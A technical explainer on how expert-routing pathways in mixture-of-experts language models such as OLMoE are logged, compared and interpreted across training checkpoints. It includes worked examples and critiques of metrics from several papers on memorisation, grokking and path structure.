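# Expert-activation pathways in language models: how they change with training and memorisation

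## Experts, routers, checkpoints and the meanings of memorisation

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a text-predicting neural network whose layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. In each layer, a small function called the router sends each piece of text through only a few experts. The experts chosen, listed layer by layer, form a pathway. Some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can run the same text through each copy and see how its pathway changes. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) did this for one open model in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They reported that the pathways of related texts grow more alike after the model has fitted those texts, and they interpreted the change as a shift from memorising to generalising. That interpretation depends on how routers learn, on the particular model, and above all on what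 counts as memorising.

### Tokens, layers and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the network as a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers updates it one layer at a time. In a transformer, the standard design, a layer has two parts. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

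Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually follows. The next-token loss measures how well the model predicts a text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each correct token, averaged over the text, so perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and the text's loss is 1.03. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one point in training, so a text's loss can be computed at each one.

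### The mixture-of-experts layer

In an ordinary ("dense") model every token uses the whole feed-forward network. An MoE layer replaces that network with N smaller ones and a router. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, write the two steps as

p = softmax(Wx)

y = Σ pᵢ Fᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the largest pᵢ

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, W is the router's learned matrix with one row per expert, Fᵢ is expert i, and y is the layer's output. The product Wx gives each expert a score. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which produces positive routing weights that sum to one.

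Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2, and receives a token with x = (2, 1). The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, −1) and (−1, 1). The scores are then 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the softmax gives routing weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs experts 1 and 2 and skips the others, discarding their 12 per cent of the weight. If expert 1 returns (1, 0) and expert 2 returns (0, 2), the output is 0.64 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 2), or about (0.64, 0.47).

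A router's choice of experts is discrete, but the weights it gives them are continuous, so a record of the choices can be misleading. With x = (1, 1.1), the same router puts 0.41 on expert 2 and 0.37 on expert 1. With x = (1.1, 1), the two weights swap. The layer does almost the same computation both times, but a log of the top-ranked expert shows a change from expert 2 to expert 1.

### Load balancing

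Without correction, routers tend to collapse onto a few experts, because an expert that gets more tokens early on also gets more training, which makes it a better choice for later tokens. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a small test with eight experts per layer. Without a mechanism to correct the imbalance, the first layer's router initially sent every token to one expert and later sent some to a second. The other six stayed nearly idle while still taking up memory. Loss on both training and held-out text was higher than in a matching run with the correction.

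The corrective is a load-balancing loss, a penalty added to the next-token loss during training:

L = N × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ, summed over all N experts

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average routing weight it gets over the batch. The penalty is large when the same experts have both high traffic and high weight. For a layer with 64 experts, 8 of them active per token, perfectly even routing gives 8, and sending every token to the same eight experts with all of the weight gives 64. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 8.07 on general web text and 8.33 on Wikipedia at the end of pre-training, so their model sits very close to even use. It stayed there when they switched the penalty off for later fine-tuning: on the fine-tuning data the value moved from 8.249 to 8.250.

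The balancing penalty affects the routing that a pathway study measures. Balanced use of experts across a broad corpus therefore doesn't show how the model organises language, because the penalty discourages uneven use. The penalty may also hide structure. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that it could keep experts from specialising in particular kinds of data, and they suggest it as one reason why earlier work found little specialisation. However, the penalty acts on averages over a batch, so the tokens of one text or subject can still favour a handful of experts as long as other texts favour different ones. A drift in routing during training could therefore come from learning about language, from the penalty, or from both, and a study has to rule out the penalty before it attributes the drift to learning.

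Gu and colleagues report that an MoE model can use its experts evenly without the load-balancing penalty when neighbouring layers share one router's parameters. However, the model used in most pathway research was trained with the penalty throughout.

### OLMoE, the usual specimen

That model is OLMoE-1B-7B, which the Allen Institute for AI and Contextual AI released in September 2024. It has 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token. Each of its 16 layers has 64 experts and a router that activates 8 of them per token, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations per layer. Mixtral, an earlier MoE model that activates 2 of 8 experts, allows 28. Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE-1B-7B from scratch on 5.133 trillion tokens, with the balancing penalty weighted at 0.01.

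Researchers favour the model because its release includes the weights, training data, code and training logs, along with a checkpoint for every 5,000 training steps, 244 in all. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared fourteen open MoE models, twelve of the others offered a single checkpoint and one, OpenMoE, offered six. The open data matters as much as the checkpoints because it lets researchers draw texts known to be in the training corpus, which is impossible when the corpus is secret.

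Each step of OLMoE's training run processed about 4.2 million tokens. Neighbouring checkpoints are about 21 billion tokens apart, so the public checkpoints can't show changes that happen faster than that. The run made about 1.3 passes over a corpus of about 4.06 trillion tokens, so roughly a quarter of the text appeared twice and most of it only once. Muennighoff and colleagues also analysed how OLMoE's routing settles during training.

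### Three senses of memorisation

Researchers use the word "memorised" for at least three different things, and much of the disagreement over pathways turns on which one is meant.

Li and colleagues study low-loss memorisation. They call a training text memorised from step t* onwards if, at every later checkpoint, its loss is below a threshold ε and within a margin δ of its loss at the final checkpoint. They set δ to 0.05 and choose a separate ε for each of four subject domains, so that 20 to 25 per cent of the sampled texts qualify before training ends. An example would be a page of organic chemistry whose loss drops to 1.6 a third of the way through training and stays there.

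The threshold for "low" loss, ε, is loose. In a robustness check on chemistry text, the authors varied it between 1.5 and 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 14 per cent, and at 1.5 about 22 per cent. Nobody could expect to reproduce such a text by sampling from the model.

Verbatim memorisation means that the model can reproduce a training text word for word, which is closer to the everyday meaning of memorisation. For example, a model that has memorised a software licence can continue from its opening line to the end without an error.

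Exception memorisation means storing items that no general rule predicts. Suppose someone trains a network on an addition table after deliberately changing a few entries, so that 3 + 4 gives 9. A network that has learned addition will get the changed entries wrong unless it stores them one by one. The same is true of wrong labels in an image collection.

A text can be memorised in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a model might give 99 tokens of a 100-token text a probability of 0.99 and the last one, a digit in a serial number, a probability of 0.001. The average loss per token is very low, about 0.08, but the model will almost never reproduce the serial number. If every correct token in a text instead has a probability of 0.4 and is always the most likely option, the loss is 0.92, more than ten times higher, but a model that always outputs its most likely token reproduces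 the whole text perfectly. Exact recall also need not involve an exception, since a model that has learned to count will continue "41, 42, 43" correctly whether or not that string was in its training data.

The last case points to the most serious gap: a low loss does not show that the model has trained on a text. A model that has learned from enough similar material can assign a low loss to standard legal phrases, a list of the months or a routine worked solution in algebra without having trained on that particular text. Li and colleagues concede that in a near single-pass run, loss may converge before training reaches the later data. They attribute this to interpolation or composition of what the model has already learned, which earlier work might have counted as generalisation. So a text that is "memorised" in their sense may be one the model has stored or one it can predict from general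 knowledge of the subject, and the loss curve alone cannot separate the two. Separating them would require a comparison with a model that did not train on the text, or at least the loss just before and just after the model trained on it.

### Grokking, and what changes in a single pass

The idea that generalisation might follow memorisation after a long delay comes from much smaller experiments. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic tables. In their best-known case, the task was division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that, when multiplied by y, leaves a remainder of x on division by 97. Each number was represented by an abstract symbol that gave no hint of its size or order. The network was trained on half of the table's 9,312 equations and tested on the other half.

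The network answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the held-out equations until step 100,000, and its accuracy on them came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. A million steps is about 110,000 passes over the training data at the paper's usual batch size of 512 equations. The authors named this late rise grokking, and the term now covers any rise in generalisation long after training loss has levelled off.

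Even in the original experiments, the delayed rise in test accuracy depended on the training setup. The headline run omitted weight decay, a standard pressure towards small parameters, to show how late the rise can come. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed for generalisation compared with most of the other interventions tested. The delay was also typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose together. For one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, test accuracy never rose substantially within the training budget, even when the network trained on 95 per cent of the table. That network had stored its equations individually, much as it would have to store exceptions, even though a rule existed.

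Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and could also eliminate it on the arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in models other than neural networks, including linear regression.

Pre-training a large language model differs from all this in more than scale. In the arithmetic runs, a network with perfect training accuracy but chance-level test accuracy must have stored the answers. A model like OLMoE trains on most texts only once, while also learning from trillions of tokens of related material, so a low loss on one text doesn't show that the model has stored that text.

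The tests also differ. Power and colleagues tested on the missing entries of the same table. Li and colleagues measure memorisation by loss on training texts, and generalisation by benchmark scores in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry after a short round of fine-tuning that teaches the model to follow instructions. They call it grokking when the benchmark score climbs well after the loss has flattened. Because the two curves use different measures on different material, a lag between them can have mundane causes. Muennighoff and colleagues found an example in OLMoE, whose score on the multiple-choice format of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, began to rise only at around one trillion tokens. They attribute the delay to the model learning the format late. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning step is partly meant to reduce this kind of artefact.

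## How a pathway is recorded and compared

To follow pathways through training, a researcher runs the same probe texts through every checkpoint and records the routing. Because the texts are fixed, any change in routing must come from the model's parameters. *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), the conference version of the study described above, took its probe texts from OLMoE's own training data. It used 10,000 texts for each of four domains: mathematical web pages, program code, books (for common sense) and wiki pages matching the keyword "Organic Chemistry". Its ten checkpoints were about 120,000 training steps apart, or roughly 500 billion tokens. The public checkpoints allow much finer spacing.

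### Logging the router

The procedure for one checkpoint is short.

1. Convert each probe text to tokens and cut it to a fixed length.
2. Run the model over the text once. The model processes the real text throughout and generates nothing, so every checkpoint gets identical input.
3. At each layer, copy the router's output for each token: the indices of the active experts and their routing weights.
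4. Store these under the text, token position, layer and training step, together with each token's loss from the same run.

Expert indices take up little space, since each OLMoE index fits in one byte. For 10,000 texts of 512 tokens, the log holds 10,000 × 512 × 16 layers × 8 experts = 655,360,000 bytes, or about 655 MB per checkpoint. Ten checkpoints need 6.6 GB and all 244 need 160 GB. Storing the routing weights of the eight active experts at two bytes each adds 1.3 GB per checkpoint, and storing those of all 64 would take 10.5 GB. The weights are worth storing because comparing indices alone exaggerates the change when two experts with nearly equal weights swap. A researcher who needs only averages over each text can compute them during the run and keep 64 numbers per layer for each text, about 41 MB in total at four bytes each, but can't then go back to individual tokens.

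Expert 9 of layer 3 is the same block of parameters at every checkpoint of a training run, so its index can be compared across checkpoints. The parameter values change during training, however, so the expert may process a text quite differently at step 100,000 and step 900,000, even if the text is routed to it both times. Separately trained models have no common numbering, so expert indices can't be compared between them.

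### Token paths and sample pathways

The simplest way to record a pathway is to keep one expert per layer for each token. Gu and colleagues keep only the top-ranked expert so that every token has a single, well-defined path, even though the smaller of their models activates four experts at a time. In OLMoE, a path recorded this way is a list of 16 numbers, one per layer, and leaves out seven of the eight experts that ran in each layer.

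Li and colleagues work with whole texts instead. At each layer they average every expert's routing weight over all the tokens of a text and rank the experts by that average. They then keep experts from the top of the ranking until the cumulative weight passes 0.7. In a small layer with four experts and a text of three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
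|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Token 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Token 3 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The mean weights of experts 1 and 2 add up to 0.75, so the entry for this layer is "1,2". If the means for experts 1 and 3 were 0.39 and 0.21 instead, the top two would add up to only 0.69 and the entry would become "1,2,3". Li and colleagues join the entries for all layers with hyphens into a string such as "3,1,5-…-9,1".

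Averaging over tokens discards which experts each token used from one layer to the next. Suppose half of text A's tokens go through expert 1 in both layers of a two-layer model, and the other half go through expert 2 in both. In text B, half the tokens go from expert 1 to expert 2, and the other half go from expert 2 to expert 1. The mean weights are the same for both texts, so their sample pathways are identical, yet no token of A follows the same path as any token of B. A sample pathway that begins "3,1-9" therefore doesn't show that any token went from expert 3 to expert 9. The average also hides how an expert's weight is distributed across tokens. An expert that gets 0.2 from every token has the same mean as a specialist that gets 0.8 from a quarter of the tokens and nothing from the rest.

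The pathway also depends on which weights go into the average. If the average includes the weights that the router drops for each token, a sample pathway can list an expert that ran for few or none of the text's tokens. If the dropped weights count as zero and the others are not rescaled, the total may never reach 0.7. Li and colleagues don't specify which weights they used for the pathways, though they specify the full set for a separate check on routing entropy.

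### Edit distance between sample pathways

Li and colleagues compare two sample pathways using the Levenshtein edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. They average this distance over pairs of texts and interpret a fall in the average as a sign that the texts have come to share computation.

The edit distance depends on what counts as a symbol. Take the pathways "3,1-9-4,2" and "3,5-9,1-4,2", each covering three layers. If every expert is a symbol, the distance is 2: replace 1 with 5 in the first layer, and insert 1 in the second. If every character is a symbol, the distance is 3, because inserting the expert also requires inserting a comma. Counting characters also makes the distance depend on how the experts are numbered, which is arbitrary. Replacing expert 12 with expert 13 takes one edit, while replacing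 it with expert 47 takes two.

Li and colleagues don't state whether they compute edit distance over characters or over experts. They apply it to pathways written as strings with commas and hyphens, which suggests characters. But in a diagram in the same paper, they represent each expert by a single letter and describe the measure as a distance between sequences of expert choices, which suggests experts.

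The reported values don't show whether the symbols being compared are experts or characters. Most distances between whole pathways are between 480 and 580. The distance between two sequences can't exceed the length of the longer one, so a distance of 540 requires a pathway of at least 540 symbols. If the symbols are experts, that means about 34 per layer. If they are characters, and each expert takes up at most two digits and a separator, 11 or 12 experts per layer could be enough. Either number is possible, since averaging over hundreds of tokens spreads the weight across many experts. With equal weights, it would take 45 of the 64 experts for the total to pass 0.7.

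The paper's layer-by-layer results add to the uncertainty. For texts that met the memorisation criterion at step 245,000, Li and colleagues plot a separate distance for each layer, with values from about 6 to 16. Editing each layer separately is enough to turn one pathway into another, so the distance between whole pathways can't be larger than the sum of the layer distances. With 16 layers, that sum is at most about 256, roughly half of what they report for whole pathways. The two sets of values therefore cannot have come from the same symbols and cut-off. The mismatch doesn't invalidate a trend within either set, but it means nobody can reproduce the numbers from the published description alone.

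Rank order adds to the distance whichever symbol is used. The entries "3,1" and "1,3" name the same two experts, but they are two edits apart, as far as "3,1" is from "7,5", which shares no experts with it. The two experts' average router weights may be 0.36 and 0.35 in one text and 0.35 and 0.36 in the other. With dozens of experts per layer, many of them with similar small weights, such reordering could make up much of the total distance. A falling distance might then mean that the same experts are used as before, but their ranking has become more similar across texts.

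Edit distance can also match unrelated experts. Suppose two texts use one expert per layer, with pathways 9, 4, 2 and 4, 2, 5. The pathways differ in every layer, but if the only symbols are expert numbers, deleting the 9 and adding a 5 at the end turns the first into the second in just two edits. This happens because the calculation matches expert 4 in the second layer with expert 4 in the first, although they are different networks with the same number. Computing the distance within each layer and adding the results would avoid the mismatch.

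Longer pathways also allow larger distances. When Li and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 on the chemistry texts, the average distance rose from roughly 340–370 to 630–680, which they attribute to the longer pathways. If routers concentrate their weight on fewer experts during training, pathways get shorter, and distances could shrink even when the texts have no more experts in common than before. The usual remedy is to normalise each distance by dividing it by the length of the longer pathway. The preprint by Li and colleagues describes the distance in its correlation analysis as normalised, but the published version omits the word, and the distances it plots over training are far too large to be normalised.

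Li and colleagues did run a check that bears on length. For each text they computed the routing entropy at every layer,

h = −Σ gₖ log gₖ, summed over all experts

where gₖ is the text's routing weight on expert k, and averaged it over the layers. The entropy is high when the weight is spread evenly and low when a few experts dominate, so it should rise and fall with the number of experts needed to reach the cut-off. Across 141,530 pairs of mathematics and code texts, the entropy had only a weak correlation with edit distance (r = 0.24, about 6 per cent of the variance). Length is therefore unlikely to explain most of the variation between pairs. But the check pooled pairs from different checkpoints and from different domains, and the average distance over all domains stays between about 525 and 555 throughout training. A weak relationship could still account for part of so small a movement.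 Reporting the average pathway length at each checkpoint would be a more direct test.

Comparing every pair of pathways also takes more computation than logging them. Ten thousand texts form about 50 million pairs, and for each pair the standard algorithm fills in a grid whose sides are the lengths of the two pathways. If each pathway has 540 symbols, comparing every pair at one checkpoint takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ elementary steps, so in practice researchers compare a sample of pairs or a subset of the texts.

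### Path frequency and path entropy

Token paths are easier to count than to compare. Gu and colleagues define the frequency of a path e as the share of tokens that follow it:

freq(e) = (number of tokens with path e) / (number of all tokens)

To summarise how widely a model spreads its tokens, they compute the entropy of these frequencies, here called path entropy:

H = −Σ freq(e) log₂ freq(e), summed over the observed paths

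Suppose four of eight tokens follow one path, two follow another, and the remaining two each follow a path of their own. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the "effective" number of paths, about 3.4, which is the number of equally common paths that would have the same entropy.

Entropy is hard to estimate because the number of possible paths far exceeds any realistic sample. A model with 16 experts in each of 24 layers has 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, possible top-ranked paths, as does OLMoE, with 64 experts in each of 16 layers. If all these paths were equally common, the entropy would be 96 bits. Gu and colleagues used a sample of 7.18 million tokens, which can contain at most 7.18 million different paths, so the calculated entropy can't exceed log₂(7,180,000), or about 22.8 bits, whatever the model does. They report 22.20 bits for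 a model with ordinary routing.

The measured entropy of 22.20 bits is close to the ceiling because most paths occurred only once. Gu and colleagues counted 6,263,708 different paths among 7.18 million tokens, so at least 5.3 million paths must have occurred exactly once. The entropy therefore mainly reflects the size of the sample. Ten times as many tokens would raise the ceiling by 3.3 bits and almost certainly raise the measured value too. For this reason, the effective path space of 4.82 million that they derive from the entropy is not an estimate of how many paths the model uses.

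The same limit weakens one of their arguments for structure in the paths. They observe that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the 10²⁹ possible paths, but 7 million tokens would occupy a tiny fraction of them even if the routers chose at random. The number of repeated paths is better evidence. Random choices would almost never produce the same 24-layer path twice, yet at least 900,000 tokens in their sample followed a path that another token had already taken. Gu and colleagues also measure 21.14 bits when neighbouring layers share router parameters, about one bit less than without sharing on the same tokens. This gap reflects real concentration, although the limit may have made it smaller.

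Counting shorter stretches avoids the problem. In *eMoE*, Tairin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) describe a system that saves memory by loading only the experts a prompt is likely to need. To find out how predictable routing is, they logged the pair of experts chosen at consecutive layers and built a matrix whose entry (i, j) counts how often expert j followed expert i. For OLMoE such a matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, so 5.12 million tokens give an average of 1,250 observations per entry, even when the log keeps only the top-ranked expert at each layer. However, a matrix of pairs can't show a pattern that spans three or more layers.

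Tairin and colleagues also report a correlation of around 0.50 between the experts that consecutive layers select in OpenMoE and Mixtral-8x7B. They calculate it by cross-correlating sequences of expert index numbers. Their description implies that the calculation treats these numbers as quantities. If so, renumbering the experts would change the result without changing the model. The matrix of pairs is better evidence for their conclusion that routing at one layer helps predict routing at the next.

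### Overlap between neighbouring layers

Expert 5 in one layer has no special connection with expert 5 in the next, so Gu and colleagues align the indices before checking whether a token stays with "the same" expert across layers. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they count how often each expert in the lower layer is active for the same token as each expert in the upper layer. They then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal one-to-one matching, to pair the experts so that the total count across the pairs is as high as possible. If tokens that use expert 5 in layer 3 mostly go on to expert 11 in layer 4, the alignment will probably renumber expert 11 as expert 5.

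After the renaming, they measure the overlap of a token's active experts in the two layers by the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If a token uses experts 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one layer and 1, 2, 3 and 7 in the next, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Gu and colleagues average this over windows of 2 to 12 layers and obtain about 0.48 for ordinary routing. They also count how many layers in a row a token keeps using the same aligned expert.

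The 0.48 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random sets of four experts out of 16 have an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.16. Alignment raises this somewhat, because it matches frequently used experts with each other even when the choices at the two layers are unrelated. A fairer baseline would be the overlap that remains after shuffling the upper layer's choices among the tokens and repeating the alignment. Gu and colleagues call their measure path consistency, but it has little in common with the pathway consistency of Li and colleagues.

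The aligned indices also give an upper limit for path entropy. In the model with ordinary routing, a token's top-ranked expert has the same aligned number at consecutive layers 62 per cent of the time. Even if the other 38 per cent of tokens scatter evenly over the 15 remaining experts, each new layer adds at most about 2.4 bits of uncertainty. The first layer can contribute 4 bits and the other 23 about 56, so the entropy of whole paths is at most about 60 bits. The true figure is probably between 22 and 60 bits, or between a few million and about 10¹⁸ effective paths. Gu and colleagues' informal derivation treats neighbouring layers under ordinary routing as almost independent, which would put the entropy near 96 bits, but the 62 per cent agreement they report rules that out for the trained model.

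### Pathway consistency

Pathway consistency concerns a single text and how smoothly its routing passes from layer to layer. Li and colleagues treat the row v for expert k in the router's matrix as that expert's embedding, and combine the rows of a layer in proportion to the text's routing weights:

e_ℓ = Σ gₖ vₖ, summed over the experts of layer ℓ

They then compare the vectors of neighbouring layers by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a model with L layers,

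C = 1 − (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ [cos(e_ℓ, e_ℓ₊₁) / (M + 0.00000001)]

where the sum runs over the L − 1 neighbouring pairs, M is the largest of their cosines, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. For four layers with cosines of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, M is 0.8, the ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.75, and C is 0.25.

Because each cosine is divided by the largest, C measures how evenly similarity is distributed over the layers and ignores its overall level. If the three cosines are all 0.1, the routing vectors of neighbouring layers are nearly perpendicular, yet every ratio is 1 and C is 0, the value for perfectly smooth routing. Cosines of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 give a higher C, 0.11, although the layers are more similar. C can therefore change when one unusually well-matched pair of layers becomes less similar.

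A more serious problem is the direction of the scale. Under the formula, C is closer to zero when routing is smoother, and Li and colleagues correctly explain that higher values mean more erratic transitions. But they also report that consistency increases after memorisation, and in their correlation table they treat its positive correlation with test accuracy as desirable. Taken literally, the formula and the table together imply that routing became more erratic as the model improved, the opposite of their conclusion. Both the explanation and the table appear in the preprint and the published version. Perhaps they computed the average ratio without subtracting it from 1, in which case the formula is wrong and the conclusion may stand. They link to no code for the measure that would confirm this.

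The axis labels for pathway distance and consistency are probably swapped in the published plot of both measures against test accuracy. The axis labelled pathway distance runs from about 0.30 to 0.32 and the one labelled consistency runs from 680 to 690, but elsewhere in the paper the consistency values for OLMoE lie between 0.24 and 0.44.

Unlike the Jaccard overlap, pathway consistency does not require aligning expert indices, because renumbering a layer's experts leaves the weighted sum of their router rows unchanged. It does require router rows from different layers to be comparable. The preprint assumes they are, while the published version cites earlier findings of strong correlations between adjacent layers. Because the rows are learned, C can also change between checkpoints even if every expert's weight for a text stays the same. A researcher could separate the effect of changing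 weights from that of changing rows by recomputing C with the weights from one checkpoint and the router rows from another.

### Recording subnetworks in dense models

A dense model has no router to log, so researchers who want to know which part of it carries out a computation have to infer a subnetwork by other means. Li and colleagues propose "virtual pathways" for dense models as future work but do not construct any.

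The nearest equivalent to a router log in a dense model is a list of the most active neurons. The researcher records the activation of each neuron in the feed-forward layers, keeps those above a threshold or, say, the top 10 per cent, and compares the sets for two texts by Jaccard similarity. The baseline for 10 per cent sets is about 0.05, the similarity of two random sets of that size. Unlike the experts missing from a router log, which did not run and so contributed nothing, the neurons left off this list did run, and many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. A neuron can also have a high activation but very little effect if its outgoing weights are small. The same technique works inside the experts of an MoE model, where the researcher can scale each neuron's activation by its expert's routing weight.

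Pruning masks are based on performance instead of activity. A mask m assigns 1 to each weight or neuron the researcher keeps and 0 to each one removed, and an optimiser looks for the mask that minimises

loss(m × θ) + λ × (number of ones in m)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, m × θ multiplies each parameter by its entry in the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small subnetworks. If 3 per cent of the weights are enough to solve addition problems, those weights form a subnetwork for addition. A mask normally describes a task or a collection of texts, since fitting one to a single text would be expensive and unstable. Very different masks may work equally well, so a low overlap between two masks doesn't prove that two tasks use different machinery. It is also possible for the search to find a subnetwork that can do the task although the intact model does it in some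 other way.

Swapping activations tests cause and effect in the intact model. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, for example "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and saves the internal activations from the first. The next step is to run the second prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the first. If the model now favours Paris, that component carries information about the country. A common score is

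effect = (swapped − original) / (donor − original)

where each term is the model's preference for Paris over Rome: with the swap, on the Italian prompt alone, and on the French prompt that donates the activation. With a preference of −2 on the Italian prompt, +3 on the French one and +1 after the swap, the effect is 3/5, or 0.6. Repeating the test for every component gives a map of the components that matter for this contrast. It takes an additional run for each component, and the map may not hold for another pair of prompts. It can also miss a component whose work another part of the model takes over.

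Interventions are useful in MoE models as well, because a router log shows that an expert ran but not whether its output made a difference. Tairin and colleagues deliberately made the routing inaccurate in a growing share of layers in OpenMoE and Mixtral, and compared each answer with that of the untouched model. When the task was classifying the sentiment of tweets or comparing headlines, the answers stayed more than 90 per cent similar even when every token went to the wrong experts. In open-ended conversation, similarity fell below 80 per cent while three-quarters of the layers still routed correctly. They measured similarity with another language model, BERT, which can give a high score to two answers in the same format even if one has the wrong label, so the 90 per cent figure may understate the effect of wrong routing. Still, the contrast between tasks suggests that the same change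 in pathways can affect one kind of text much more than another, a difference that an edit distance between pathways doesn't capture.

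## What tokens on the same pathway have in common

Two tokens might go through the same top-ranked expert at every layer from 8 to 16 for several reasons. They might be the same word, or different words with the same grammatical role. They might come from texts on the same subject. Or the model might be performing the same computation on both, even if they differ in all these ways. Several of these explanations are often true at once, because texts on one subject tend to use the same words in similar sentences. Li and colleagues treat more similar pathways as a sign of shared computation, so their argument depends on the last explanation being true even when the others aren't.

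### The part of a token's state that sets its route

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits every hidden state (a token's vector as it reaches the router) into two perpendicular parts. The router-visible part is the projection onto the space spanned by the rows of the router's weight matrix. The router-blind part is the remainder, which doesn't affect the router's scores.

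Suppose a router has two experts, whose rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and receives the hidden state (3, 1, 5). The scores are 3 and 1, the visible part of the state is (3, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 to −20 does not change the routing, but the chosen expert receives the whole state, so its output may be quite different.

In a real model, a router's scores depend on only a small part of the hidden state. OLMoE's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions and each of its routers has 64 rows, so this part has at most 64 dimensions, about 3 per cent of the total. Two tokens with identical scores can differ in any way in the other 1,984.

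Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models, OLMoE among them, with 7 to 106 billion parameters and 32 to 128 experts per layer. On about 2 million tokens of web text, they trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the top-ranked expert from each part:

| Input to the probe | Expert at the same layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
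| Router-blind part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99 per cent mainly confirms that they computed the split correctly, since a probe that learned the router's own weights would always be right. The 67 per cent is more instructive. The blind part can't influence the choice at its own layer, but it still predicts that choice because the two parts of a hidden state are correlated. Routing could correlate with language or part of speech in the same way, without the router using either.

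Ye and colleagues interpret the second column as evidence that experts transform the blind part and that some of the result becomes visible to the next router. They say the visible part rotates from layer to layer and carries almost no information about the next choice. But 35 per cent is far above chance, which is roughly 1 to 3 per cent for 32 to 128 evenly used experts. It also fits Tairin and colleagues' finding that routing at one layer helps predict routing at the next.

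Some of the rotation comes from how it is measured. Each layer has its own router, so a hidden state would have a different visible part at each of two neighbouring layers even if it passed between them unchanged. The low cosine similarity between neighbouring visible parts therefore shows that neighbouring routers use different directions, but not that the experts changed the hidden state.

Ye and colleagues also used the probes to test which part encodes a text's language, the token's identity and its position. In all six models these features were easier to recover from the blind part, especially in the middle layers, and they conclude that routing in those layers bypasses these features. But the comparison favours the blind part, which in OLMoE has about 31 times as many dimensions as the visible part and so would hold more information about almost anything. They report no control using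 a random slice of the hidden state as small as the visible part.

A single routing decision uses even less of the hidden state than the visible part. Router weights tend to be largest on the dimensions where hidden states already have the largest values. In OLMoE, a probe given only the 40 dimensions with the largest values predicted the top-ranked expert correctly about half the time, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for 40 random dimensions. One decision therefore sorts tokens only coarsely, and any finer distinction has to come from the sequence of decisions.

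### Words grouped by path

To see what sequences of experts add, Ye and colleagues logged about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. They grouped tokens whose top-ranked experts matched at every layer from 8 to 16, the range where the visible part held the least information about surface features.

One group contained "Exhibition", "Showcase" and two Chinese words for exhibition. Another contained "overseas" and two Chinese equivalents. A third contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and a Chinese term for blood lipids, and a fourth contained Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo. Shared meaning or subject is the better explanation for these groups. Spelling can't explain them, and neither can grammar alone, since "cholesterol" and "Exhibition" are both nouns but took different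 paths.

Ye and colleagues describe the examples as representative of thousands of similar groups, but they don't report what share of the 10 million tokens belonged to such a group. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 3.5 × 10¹³ paths, so many tokens probably followed a path that no other token took, as most did in Gu and colleagues' 24-layer count. The examples describe only tokens that shared a path with others.

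Their numerical test used a stand-in for paths, because a blind part has no path of its own to compare. At each layer they sorted tokens into 32 clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups nearby vectors, and then collected tokens that fell into the same clusters at all nine layers. They did this separately for the visible parts, the blind parts and the full hidden states. From each they sampled 100 groups, dropped the 5 per cent or so that an automated scorer rated uninterpretable, and counted the different tokens among ten examples:

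| Clustered by | Different tokens per ten examples |
|---|---|
| Router-visible part | 4.3 |
| Full hidden state | 1.4 |
| Router-blind part | 1.1 |

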